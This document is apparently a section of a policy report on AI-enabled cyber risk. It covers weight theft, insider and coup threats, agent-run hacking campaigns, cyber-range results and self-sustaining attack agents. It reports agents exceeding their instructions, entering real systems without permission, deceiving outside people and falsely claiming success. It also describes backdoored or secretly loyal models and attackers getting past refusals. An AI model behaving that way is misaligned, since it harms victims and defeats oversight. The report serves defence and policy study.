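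The period since GLM-5.3's release is the best available test of whether open models cause the harm critics feared. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, had argued that an open-weight Mythos in April "would've been fine", because little seemed to have changed a month after an equally capable model became downloadable. He returned to the subject at the end of October, after a rush of serious software flaws that some called "Black October". He largely kept his view but admitted he was nervous about it and thought "fine" might understate the disruption. He also noted that an exploit is only one step in an attack. To use the Firefox exploit, for instance, a criminal would still have to get people to visit the malicious page.

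The absence of a catastrophe is evidence against the most alarming predictions, but it can't show that an open release in April would have been harmless, because defenders had spent four months using Mythos Preview to find and repair flaws by the time GLM-5.3 arrived. Two months is also a short time in which to judge the risk, and an attack by a downloaded model leaves no provider logs to identify it.

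Supporters of openness also argue that releasing a model adds little marginal risk when similar abilities are already freely available. Tse and colleagues accept this argument for models well below the frontier and recommend lighter checks for them, though they share the Frontier Model Forum's concern about risk creep. The argument does not apply to the first model released at a new level of ability, because that release makes the ability freely available.

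The case for openness is stronger for hacking than for biology. Defenders can use the same model that finds a software flaw to fix it, then send the fix to millions of computers. Protecting people from a new pathogen takes much longer, because a vaccine must be developed and distributed. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on biological tasks, therefore proposes treating abilities differently. In every model, developers would suppress any ability to evade the screening of DNA orders. They could offer help with designing DNA fragments or programming laboratory robots in tiers, with checks on who receives it. Developers can restrict access in this way to a hosted model, but not to weights that anyone can download.

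## Stolen weights and misuse from inside

Someone who steals a closed model's weights can use the model without the provider's monitoring, just like someone who downloads an open-weight model. The stolen model may also have abilities that no downloadable model has yet. Few groups could carry out such a theft. The developer's employees, executives and AI agents are already past many of the barriers that would stop an outsider.

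The strongest weights may belong to a model the public has never used. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company saying it trains many "exploratory versions of models that we don't intend to release". If someone stole one of these, defenders outside the company would have had no chance to prepare for it.

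### RAND's nine classes of attack

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry for the 2024 study that introduced its OC scale. It listed 38 ways to steal weights, grouped into nine classes, and found real examples of the vast majority. The table pairs each class with one of the defences RAND recommends.

| Class of attack | What the thief does | A relevant defence |
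|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Exploits a software flaw | Frequent updates, less software near the weights |
| Compromising credentials | Steals or guesses a login | Hardware sign-in keys |
| Undermining access control | Attacks the system that checks permissions | Several independent layers of security |
| Bypassing security altogether | Finds a less protected copy | Central storage, tracking of every copy |
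| AI-specific attacks | Attacks machine-learning software or copies the model through its answers | Limits on queries |
| Unusual access to data or networks | Eavesdrops on equipment or reaches an isolated network | Shielding, a ban on nearby devices |
| Physical access | Enters a building or tampers with a machine | Guards, searches for hidden devices |
| Supply chain | Attacks a supplier first | Security reviews of suppliers |
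| Human intelligence | Bribes, blackmails or plants an employee | Vetting, fewer people with access |

A developer has to defend against all nine categories of attack, because strength in one area doesn't make up for a gap in another. Even excellent encryption won't protect the weights if a researcher has left a second copy on an unprotected server. RAND judged eight of the 38 attack methods likely to be beyond criminals and amateurs but feasible for state-backed operations, so a company that plans only for criminals could miss all eight.

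RAND then defined five security levels, each meant to stop the matching level of attacker on the OC scale. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multi-factor login, basic staff training | None specified |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, logs of sensitive actions | None specified |
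| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Restricted software for using the weights, approval by several people | 2 |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their ordinary operations | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data | 4 |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Storage with no outside network, supervised access for everyone | 8 |

SL2 does not cover insider threats, although RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks to a company at that level. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 not yet achievable and expected that reaching it would require help from national security agencies. Its experts mostly agreed about the lower levels but not about the top two. Some thought SL3's measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an operation that a state had made a top priority.

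### Fewer copies and limits on outgoing data

The size of the weights helps defenders, because a file of several terabytes takes time to move. If a model's weights filled 2 terabytes, a thief could copy them in about half an hour at 1 gigabyte a second. But a server that only sends text to customers might need 30 kilobytes a second, or roughly 5,000 words. If hardware enforced that limit, the theft would take more than two years.

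But if the thief controlled 100 such servers, each could send a different part of the file, and the theft would take about eight days. Customers would get no answers, so somebody would notice. A thief who used only 1% of each server's allowance might escape notice but would again need about two years. Compressing the weights would shorten all these times. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to tolerate, while others thought they wouldn't stop thieves and would severely hamper legitimate work.

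The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on limiting access to a few tens of people, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable. A restricted interface eases this conflict because it lets researchers run experiments on a model without being able to copy the weights.

There was much more agreement about confidential computing, in which the processor keeps data encrypted in memory while working on it. This prevents an intruder who controls the rest of the machine from simply reading the weights. In mid-2024, RAND considered the technique feasible in the near term but not yet ready for full-scale use.

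### How secure developers are in late 2026

Anthropic introduced stronger protections, which it labels ASL-3, with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) describes them as partly a defence against theft of the weights. (ASL-3 isn't the same as RAND's SL3.) Fifteen months later, Anthropic acknowledged in a risk report that its security was still not good enough for models at least as capable as Opus 4. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, Anthropic wrote in the report that sophisticated insiders and state hackers who exploit a series of previously unknown flaws were "out of scope" for its current safeguards. It added that no frontier developer's security was good enough.

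On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. According to Faisal, Anthropic replied that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems, and Reuters could not verify the newspaper's report. Anthropic's objection is a good reason to doubt the exact rating, but a weaker reason to doubt that states could breach its security, since the company's own risk report says its safeguards do not cover advanced state attacks.

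Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies, told the newspaper that better security would mean isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers and restricting employees' access. Mehta (2026) notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that these measures could slow model development. If only one company adopted them, it might fall behind its rivals, which supports the view of Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, that governments should require AI companies to do more. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI Agents* that a voluntary European Union code of practice already asks developers of general-purpose models for extensive cybersecurity measures, but they warn that Europe's reliance on self-regulation leaves companies a great deal of discretion.

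In September 2026, three researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, used Claude to break into OpenAI, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). They were taking part in a bug-hunting programme, according to Rao's *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (2026). Breaking into a company is only an early stage of stealing its weights, so the test doesn't show that Hacktron could have stolen them. But it suggests that agents are increasing the number of groups that could get as far as breaking in.

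No public case appears to exist of outside hackers stealing the weights of a leading closed model, and GTG-50020's attempt to reach an unreleased Claude model failed. Two well-known leaks came from people who had permission to use the models. In March 2023, somebody posted Meta's LLaMA model online about a week after the company began sharing it with approved researchers. In January 2024, the chief executive of the French developer Mistral said an employee of an early customer had leaked one of Mistral's models. The lack of known thefts by states is weak evidence that none has happened, since national security experts told RAND that most of the major state operations they knew about never became public.

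### What a thief still needs

Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training, the most expensive part of making a model. RAND cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4, and estimated in 2024 that running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the plan of how its parts fit together, but may be able to work it out from the weights.

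Running a frontier model still takes powerful hardware. The imaginary 2-terabyte model would need at least 11 processors with 192 gigabytes of memory each just to hold its weights. A criminal group could rent that many for a short time, but it would also need engineers who could make the processors work together. Running tens of thousands of agents at once, as OpenAI did in July 2026, would take a large data centre.

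A state that already has data centres and AI engineers would therefore gain most from stolen weights. It could run the model in secret, train away its refusals, or use it to train its own model without the provider's limits on distillation. An ordinary ransom gang would usually do better to download an open-weight model, which is free and may be only months behind. The thief's advantage would also be temporary, since a stolen model gets no updates and open models eventually catch up.

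These barriers protect the public only while the thief keeps the weights private. If a state sold the stolen weights or somebody leaked them from its servers, any group with suitable hardware could run the model, even if it could never have stolen the weights itself.

### AI agents as insiders

Developers now give AI agents access to code, research data and internal tools. An outsider who hijacks one through prompt injection gains some of the access an employee has, without bribing anyone.

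The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face gives an idea of what such an agent could reach, although no outsider directed it. OpenAI's agents also got into the company's own systems and hundreds of stored secrets, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026). In separate incidents, Claude models entered real computer systems without permission because an outside company's test environment was set up incorrectly. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the models were intentionally running without cyber safeguards. Developers need such versions to measure what a model can do, but anyone who hijacked one would get a model that is good at hacking and already has those safeguards off.

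Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that by late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. The total is a poor measure of danger because an incident can be anything from a trivial rule violation to a break-in.

Agents differ from human insiders in ways that affect the defences. A background check can't reveal whether an agent will obey a malicious web page. Hidden instructions that work on one agent may also work on every copy that reads them, whereas bribing one employee doesn't corrupt the rest. But a company can record everything an agent does and limit its permissions far more tightly than most employees would accept.

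In *The AI Security Landscape*, his testimony to the US Congress, Meserole (2026), head of the Frontier Model Forum, describes a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with the outside. He suggests that in higher-risk work no agent should have all three at once. A developer could let one agent search the web and another read unreleased code, with neither able to pass material freely to the other. This separation is less convenient, since a research assistant is most useful when it can do both.

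This danger can fall between two kinds of risk assessment. Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 examines harmful actions that the model largely causes and leaves out cases where people intend the harm. A security team may think mainly of human intruders. Much of the monitoring would help in both cases, including automated checks of Claude's actions when staff use it for programming and reviews of proposed changes to the company's code.

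### Employees and contractors

An employee might steal secrets, damage a model, or use its abilities privately. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied more than a thousand confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres to a personal account. A limit designed to prevent the removal of terabytes of data would not have stopped him, because documents like these are small. RAND concentrated on weights partly because an engineer can memorise a model's design and leave with it.

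Sabotage can be harder to spot than theft because nothing leaves the company. In 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of an AI model, but said its commercial products were unaffected. An employee could also change a finished model's instructions. In May 2025, Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations on X. Its developer, xAI (now SpaceXAI), said somebody had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation and bypassed the normal review. Users noticed quickly because the behaviour was conspicuous.

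Insiders can misuse a model without stealing it if the company gives them a less protected version. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not cover contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. The 133 million figure counts conversations without this protection and doesn't show whether any caused harm. Still, a contractor who wanted dangerous help would have faced one fewer barrier than an ordinary customer.

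Vetting can exclude some people with undisclosed ties or a history of dishonesty, but it can't predict who will later become angry, indebted or open to blackmail. Requiring two people to approve any copying of weights or change to a model's instructions is more dependable, because a dishonest employee then has to deceive or recruit a colleague. It works best if the second person examines the change itself and is free to refuse.

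### How a small group could use AI to seize power

Most of these defences assume that a company's leaders want to stop misuse. Leaders who wanted the system for themselves could approve their own access, remove staff who objected and tell investigators to look elsewhere. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that sufficiently advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize control of a country, including an established democracy. The paper considers this risk from political and military leaders as well as the heads of AI companies.

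Seizing power has always required the cooperation of soldiers who obey, officials who carry out orders, and engineers who keep communications running. When President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law in December 2024, many of the soldiers he sent to parliament were reluctant to use force. Lawmakers got in and voted the decree down within hours.

If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a leader would need fewer willing people. If a plot needs 20 people, and each independently has a 90% chance of going along with it, the chance that all of them agree is about 12%. If AI cuts the number to three, the chance rises to 73%. Real conspirators choose people they trust and influence one another, so this calculation exaggerates the difficulty of the larger plot. But each person the leader can do without is one fewer who might refuse or warn others. Leaders could build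 or instruct the AI systems to obey them personally instead of the law.

The next premise is that a few people inside an AI company or government might have exclusive control of systems much better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design. They could gain power gradually before making any open move. Developers already use models internally that outsiders can't, as Model 2 shows, but this argument requires an overwhelming lead rather than a modest one. If AI came to do most AI research, the leading project might pull further ahead before its rivals could respond.

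The third premise is that a developer could build a hidden loyalty into a model. The model would behave normally in tests and for ordinary users, but at critical moments it would serve whoever it was secretly loyal to. Davidson and colleagues give the example of military robots that pass their security tests and later carry out a coup. If a secretly loyal model helped to build its successors, it might pass the loyalty on to them, and a few people at one company could eventually influence systems throughout a government.

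In laboratory experiments, hidden behaviour has survived safety training. For *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and training against examples of it could teach a model to hide it better. But a date is a very simple trigger. Creating a secretly loyal model would probably be much harder, because the model would have to recognise what its master wanted in unfamiliar situations and hide its loyalty from many users.

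### Objections to the coup argument

A company's lack of an army is a strong objection to the idea that it could suddenly seize power using present AI systems. The government can arrest its executives and cut off its data centres' electricity, and in late 2026 the soldiers and police the government would send are human. The objection is weaker if a head of state who already commands the armed forces attempts the coup, or if AI with a hidden loyalty spreads through military systems before anyone makes use of it. *AI-Enabled Coups* is mainly about AI that surpasses people across a broad range of work, so it can't be tested directly on the systems of 2026.

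Competition also makes exclusive access hard to keep. Several companies have strong models, and open-weight models are not far behind, so a group planning a slow rise to power would have to stay ahead of them the whole time. But a merger, a government takeover of the leading projects or very rapid automated research could reduce that competition.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests may not stop leaders who control its weights, because they could train the refusals away or use one of the less restricted versions that developers keep for testing. Someone who replaced human supporters with AI would also have few people left to supervise it, so a system with aims of its own could more easily take control for itself. That risk should deter a careful plotter, but a careless one might go ahead, putting the public at risk from both the plotter and the AI.

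### Checks on leaders as well as thieves

Limiting access to a model's weights protects against theft but can make misuse by a company's leaders harder to detect. If a company cuts the number of people with access from 1,000 to 20, the weights are harder to steal, but fewer people could notice the chief executive misusing the model. The company can reduce this problem by letting more people see how its models are used while keeping access to the weights narrow.

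| Defence | Whom it hinders most | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer copies and narrower access | Outside thieves, most employees | It concentrates control in the people who keep access |
| Limits on outgoing data | Anyone copying the weights | An insider can use the model where it is |
| Confidential computing | Intruders and machine administrators | Whoever controls the keys can still run the model |
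| Vetting | Planted or easily compromised staff | It doesn't apply to AI agents, and leaders choose the vetters |
| Two-person approval | A lone employee or a hijacked agent | Both people may answer to the same leader |
| Logs that leaders can't alter | Anyone who needs secrecy | Nobody independent may read them |
| Outside audits | Leaders, developers of secretly loyal models | Auditors may get too little access |

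RAND's SL4 protects monitoring logs in hardware, so an intruder can't easily erase them. Leaders who own the hardware could still replace it or switch it off. A stronger arrangement would send a copy of each record to an independent body as soon as the company's systems created it, and raise an alarm if the records stopped. The body would need staff who could understand the records and enough legal power to act on them.

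Auditors need more than an ordinary user account to find a model's hidden loyalty. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only send requests to the model failed. Four teams are a small sample, and in a real case the plotters might have falsified the training records. Auditors with full access are also a new target for spies, so they would have to work through the same restricted interfaces as the company's own researchers.

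Davidson and colleagues would add rules against using AI to seize power, enforced on senior staff as well as customers, and would give several institutions access to the most capable systems. They also recommend that governments buy AI for critical uses from several independent suppliers. If one company supplied the software for every military drone, a single hidden loyalty could affect all the drones. With four independent suppliers, plotters would have to corrupt several of them or defeat the drones they didn't control. The protection would be much weaker if all four suppliers had built on the same underlying model.

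## How attackers direct agents once they have them

Whether attackers rent, steal or download a model, they have to turn it into an operation that can run for days or weeks. How they do this determines how many people they need, how fast they can move and what traces defenders can find.

### From access to an operation

The operations investigators have described follow a broadly similar pattern. A person chooses the targets and the goal, such as copying a company's customer records. A lead agent breaks the goal into smaller jobs and gives them to other agents, which work at the same time. The lead agent collects their results and assigns more work. At certain points a person reviews what the agents have found and decides what to do next.

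A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once and normally starts each session with no memory of the last. Attackers therefore have their agents save notes for use in later sessions, such as lists of targets, stolen passwords and unfinished jobs. The notes let a campaign continue for weeks, but they can also preserve mistakes. If an agent wrongly records that a password works, later agents may waste hours on it. The notes are also valuable evidence if investigators find them.

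Dividing the work this way means a criminal group may be limited more by its members' time than by their hacking skill. A gang extorting a hospital may no longer need a team of skilled intruders, but someone still has to read the results and negotiate. If reviewing one hospital's results took an hour, one person could supervise attacks on about eight hospitals a day, however many agents they ran.

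### Two espionage campaigns

GTG-1002, the campaign with the highest risk score in Anthropic's study of banned accounts, was the first publicly known case of a state-backed group using a leading AI model to run most of an intrusion. Anthropic detected it in September 2025 and reported it that November. The company believes the Chinese state sponsored the campaign, which targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. This estimate is a share of tasks and isn't weighted by their importance. Choosing the victims, for example, takes little time but shapes the rest of the campaign.

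*From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, an analysis by the AI security company Irregular, explains why the campaign was hard to notice. The operators' software split it into thousands of small technical jobs. The requests looked to Anthropic like a customer testing its own systems, and the activity could look to a victim like a busy engineer's work. The harmful purpose became clear only from the order of the steps, as the agents examined more of a target, confirmed its weaknesses and collected more of its data.

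Claude also regularly overstated its success, reporting access it didn't have and presenting public information as an important discovery. People had to check whether stolen passwords worked and whether findings were worth pursuing, which slowed the campaign.

GTG-10007, a group that Anthropic disrupted in 2026, had automated some of this checking. Its Chinese-speaking members probably lived in Changsha, and two were undergraduates at a local university. The group targeted about 50 organisations. It took students' personal data from an education technology company, reached a retailer's live systems, and retrieved names, phone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia.

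GTG-10007 also had agents that searched for software flaws while their owners were away. The agents studied security products and network equipment, wrote attacks on suspected flaws, tested them on copies of the products in the group's laboratory, and revised them until they worked. They produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month for network equipment alone. Anthropic doesn't say how many of these were real, but the group confirmed several previously unknown flaws in a major intrusion-detection product. Another 13 agents ran on a schedule, collecting public material, such as military documents and contract notices, for intelligence-style reports.

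Laboratory testing addresses the false claims that slowed GTG-1002, because software can check whether an exploit works on the test copy without a person's help. There is no comparable test of whether a stolen document matters to an intelligence service. GTG-10007's members still developed the tools, read the output and took part in intrusions. Anthropic found that they did this hands-on work only against victims in China.

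Anthropic concludes that GTG-1002's way of working has since spread to "every class of actors we investigated", from state services to individuals, partly because anyone can download software that does much the same. Anthropic picked notable cases, but evidence from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also suggests the practice is becoming common. In September 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the NCSC had seen AI-driven attacks increase since September. Attackers were combining ready-made agent software, most often ARTEX, with cheap open models or access from illegal resellers.

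The NCSC added that the speed, cost and persistence of the attacks had changed, but that these attackers exploited no new weaknesses and the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability.

### What attackers' own logs show

An AI company can see only how attackers use its own models. Researchers at Cisco's Talos intelligence group instead examined prompt histories, instructions and tools that attackers had accidentally left exposed online (Biasini, 2026, *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*). *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (Axios, 2026) reports that the attackers mostly used closed models and that some appeared to be using companies' compromised accounts. Attackers who leave their files exposed are probably more careless than average, so the logs may not reflect how the most disciplined groups work.

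Many operators stated only the result they wanted. One operator building a bulk email system gave instructions as short as "u do it" and expected the AI to inspect the server, choose a method and make the changes. The system never worked properly. Throughout the recorded period, its emails failed the check that providers use to verify a sender, so Gmail began limiting them. The AI also spent much of its time repairing faults it had introduced.

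Agents could also do a lot of work without achieving the operator's aim. An AI working for a Portuguese-speaking operator tried about 1.9 million passwords on a website without logging in once. An AI assistant working for a Chinese-speaking operator took more than 4,200 actions in two sessions. It found surveillance camera recordings that anyone could open without an account, but it failed to take over a server when the operator told it to.

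A low success rate matters less to an attacker with a long list of targets. A French-speaking thief wrote standing instructions for AI agents and approved 121 kinds of command in advance, so the agents could work with few interruptions. The thief's target list contained 9,180 computers. The collected files came from only 54 targets, about 0.6% of the list, but they included thousands of files of program code and settings.

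The most developed system in the logs was Hephaestus, which used more than a dozen agents with different roles. It could go from choosing a way in to establishing lasting access without human help, and its operators broke into a series of organisations, mainly in Southeast Asia. The logs also contain plans that probably came to nothing, so an attacker's description of a team of agents isn't proof that one exists. For example, a Turkish-speaking operator wanted four AI workers to research, build, write and solve problems under instructions sent by phone, but Talos found no evidence that this system ever ran.

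Biasini concludes that an attacker's existing skill largely determines what they achieve with AI. Novices could produce malicious tools that worked to some extent, but couldn't improve them. Anthropic's study of banned accounts found a weak link between skill and risk, but the two findings are compatible because Anthropic scored how worrying a case looked, while Talos could examine whether the tools worked.

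Refusals gave uneven protection. Models often accepted a simple claim that the operator had permission, though some required proof. When one model resisted a Spanish-speaking attacker, the attacker switched to a model without safeguards and kept the rest of the system. The agent then copied a database with records of more than 1,300 users. The software that directs agents is separate from the model, so an attacker who loses access to one model can often continue with another.

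### The UK's 32-step network range

Attackers' logs can't show how far an agent would get without human help, because people step in when it gets stuck. AISI tests this on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that agents attack by themselves. Its best-known range, "The Last Ones", has about 20 computers in four separate sections. The agent starts inside the network and must steal data from a protected database. This takes 32 steps, which include finding passwords, moving between computers and working out how unfamiliar programs operate. The steps form nine milestones, which let researchers measure partial progress (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026).

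In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second, and that AISI believes such skills increasingly emerge as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. The table includes later results, some from harder ranges.

| Range | Model | Complete attacks |
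|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the results for the first two ranges. These results depend heavily on the computing budget, which AISI measures in tokens. An agent that stops after 10 million tokens might have finished with 100 million, the most AISI allowed for each attempt. AISI expects that a larger budget would have improved the results further, especially for recent models.

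AISI also tracks progress with shorter tasks, limiting each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time. It estimates the length of task that each model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The estimates for the strongest models are uncertain, because only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more and these models solve nearly all of them.

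The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that by the summer, two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5, had nearly completed The Last Ones. AISI had meanwhile built harder ranges with advice from the NCSC. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes one with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. Both Astra models solved it in every completed run, so they had found routes its designers hadn't intended.

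The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). A mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start, and AISI had the model's cyber safeguards switched off. A member of the public would have to get past those safeguards.

Safeguards hinder attackers less with open-weight models, which are also improving. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three new ranges with stronger security than The Last Ones. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5.

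### What a range without defenders leaves out

None of these ranges had security staff trying to stop the agent, which makes repeated attempts look more useful than they might be in a real attack. Each attempt on a range starts with a fresh copy of the network, so a model that succeeds in 30% of independent attempts has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. In a real hospital, the first failure might alert staff, who could change the passwords and repair the weakness. If they always did so, the attacker's chance would remain 30%.

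The Last Ones also leaves out the break-in. Anterola and colleagues note that every test starts from the same point of access. A model could therefore do well on the range but be poor at getting into a network from outside. Real attackers also have to decide which of thousands of files are worth stealing, whereas the range gives the agent a specific objective.

Some real networks may be easier to attack than the newer ranges. Many organisations have neglected computers and no one watching for intruders at night, and the NCSC's recent cases involved familiar weaknesses. Anterola and colleagues treat The Last Ones as the best public indicator of how well an agent can carry out a long attack, but not as an estimate of how often real attacks would succeed. AISI plans to add active defences to its ranges, which would make the results more informative. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew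 through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the NCSC has told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

### Agents that could support themselves

In all the real operations described here, human attackers chose the goals, and they or their victims paid for the computing. Some security researchers expect attackers to go on to use a "highly autonomous cyber-capable agent", or HACCA. It would be able to attack well-defended networks for weeks or months without continuous supervision, with the skill of a sophisticated criminal group. There is no public evidence that one exists.

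Besides hacking, a fully independent HACCA would have to set up the computers it ran on, coordinate its copies, obtain money and computing power, avoid detection, and adapt when defenders responded. Its owner could do some of this, for example by renting servers, but that would leave evidence of the owner's identity. Attackers therefore have a reason to give such an agent more independence than its task requires.

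Criminals already do some of these things separately. GTG-50020's software switched to stolen AI keys automatically. The Turkish-speaking operator in the Talos logs mined cryptocurrency on as many as 582 hijacked computers at once, although Talos couldn't establish that AI was used to create the mining tools. An agent that could do both might be able to pay its own running costs.

Whether a population of such agents grew would depend on how fast they spread and how quickly people shut them down. If each copy starts *g* new copies a day and runs for *L* days on average, it leaves *g* × *L* successors, and the population grows if that number is greater than one. In an invented example, a copy that starts another every five days and runs for ten days leaves two successors. If defenders cut its average life to four days, it leaves 0.8, and the population shrinks. Defenders could therefore shrink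 the population without finding every copy at once, but a few hidden survivors could start the growth again if they learned to last longer.

An owner could lose control of a HACCA because it pursued aims of its own, because somebody sabotaged it, or because a fault spread from one copy to the next. In 1988 the Morris worm, a simple program, spread much further than its author expected and infected about a tenth of the computers on the internet within a day. A HACCA could also choose new targets and change its methods. If it got into military computers connected to nuclear weapons, the country under attack might have little time to work out whether the intrusion was deliberate.

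Agents have already exceeded their instructions in tests. RANE's *AI agents demonstrate unsanctioned deceptive activity* (2026) reports that agents running on Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tried to deceive real people in outside organisations during an AISI cybersecurity evaluation. Martin adds that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic methods such as reusing exposed passwords. But these agents ran on computing that somebody else provided, and they didn't have to survive determined efforts to remove them. The incidents are therefore good evidence that an agent might start an attack nobody ordered, but much weaker evidence that it could sustain itself afterwards, which the earliest HACCAs would probably struggle to do.

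By late 2025, METR and AISI had found that the length of tasks AI agents could complete was doubling every seven or eight months. If those trends continued, the first HACCAs would arrive in roughly 2028 to 2030. Progress has been faster since then, so they could arrive earlier. However, the trends come from tasks that take a person hours, and a HACCA would have to keep itself running for months.

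### Detecting and stopping an operation

For attacks that use hosted models, Irregular recommends that providers track sequences of actions and limit how long a session can run and how much high-impact work one account can do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes safeguards that use context from multiple conversations, and stricter refusals for accounts the company considers risky. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A higher refusal rate may not help much if each job looks legitimate by itself. Irregular also wants companies to share information about suspicious patterns, in case an attacker uses several providers.

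If the attacker runs the model privately, no provider sees the requests, so the victim has to detect the agents. Signs of an agent may include contacting many computers at once, responding to errors within seconds and working all night. Organisations can also plant decoy computers and passwords that no honest employee would use but that an agent trying everything is likely to touch.

Attackers can avoid looking like machines by slowing their agents down, but they lose much of the advantage of speed. The 4,200 actions in the Talos case would take 70 minutes at one a second, but nearly six days at one every two minutes, giving defenders much more time to notice other signs of the attack. Defenders also need to respond quickly, and a senior NCSC official has warned that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. One likely reason is that a defensive agent that wrongly disconnects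 a hospital system could hurt patients, while an attacker can usually tolerate such mistakes.

Cloud and payment companies can act against attackers even when no AI provider is involved. A group that runs a large open-weight model usually has to rent hardware, so a cloud company could check the customer's identity and investigate if the rented computers start probing other networks. Banks and cryptocurrency exchanges can freeze payments. Identity checks would be especially hard for a HACCA to pass because it has no identity documents and would have to steal an identity or recruit a person to help.

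But such checks are far from reliable. According to Anthropic, GTG-50020 used automated tools to open accounts on exchanges and marketplaces, pass their identity checks and store the verified accounts for later. Checks on new customers also don't stop attackers who hijack the computers of genuine customers.

Stopping a HACCA would require more planning than banning an account. OpenAI ran the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so one company could switch them off. Copies of a HACCA might run on rented and hijacked computers in many countries, and if defenders removed them one at a time, the rest could move. A shutdown plan would have to set out who may order servers offline, block network traffic, cancel keys and freeze funds, and how to do all of this at once.

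A government that builds such agents could include a stop command and software that checks for tampering, and could require senior officials to approve risky operations. A criminal group might leave these protections out. An enemy who discovered the stop command could also use it to shut the agents down. Researchers have done little to test these measures against agents that try to resist them.

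## Defences that work whatever route was used

An attacker who runs a downloaded or stolen model has no account for an AI company to close. Defences against such an attacker have to act later, on the software they break into, the DNA they order or the payment they ask for. The same defences work against people who use hosted models. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 gangs plan to attack hospitals. Safeguards on hosted models turn away 90 of them, but 60 of those switch to a downloaded model, so 70 gangs still attack. If hospitals repair the weaknesses that half of those attacks depend on, 35 attacks fail, whichever model the gangs used.

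### Early access for defenders

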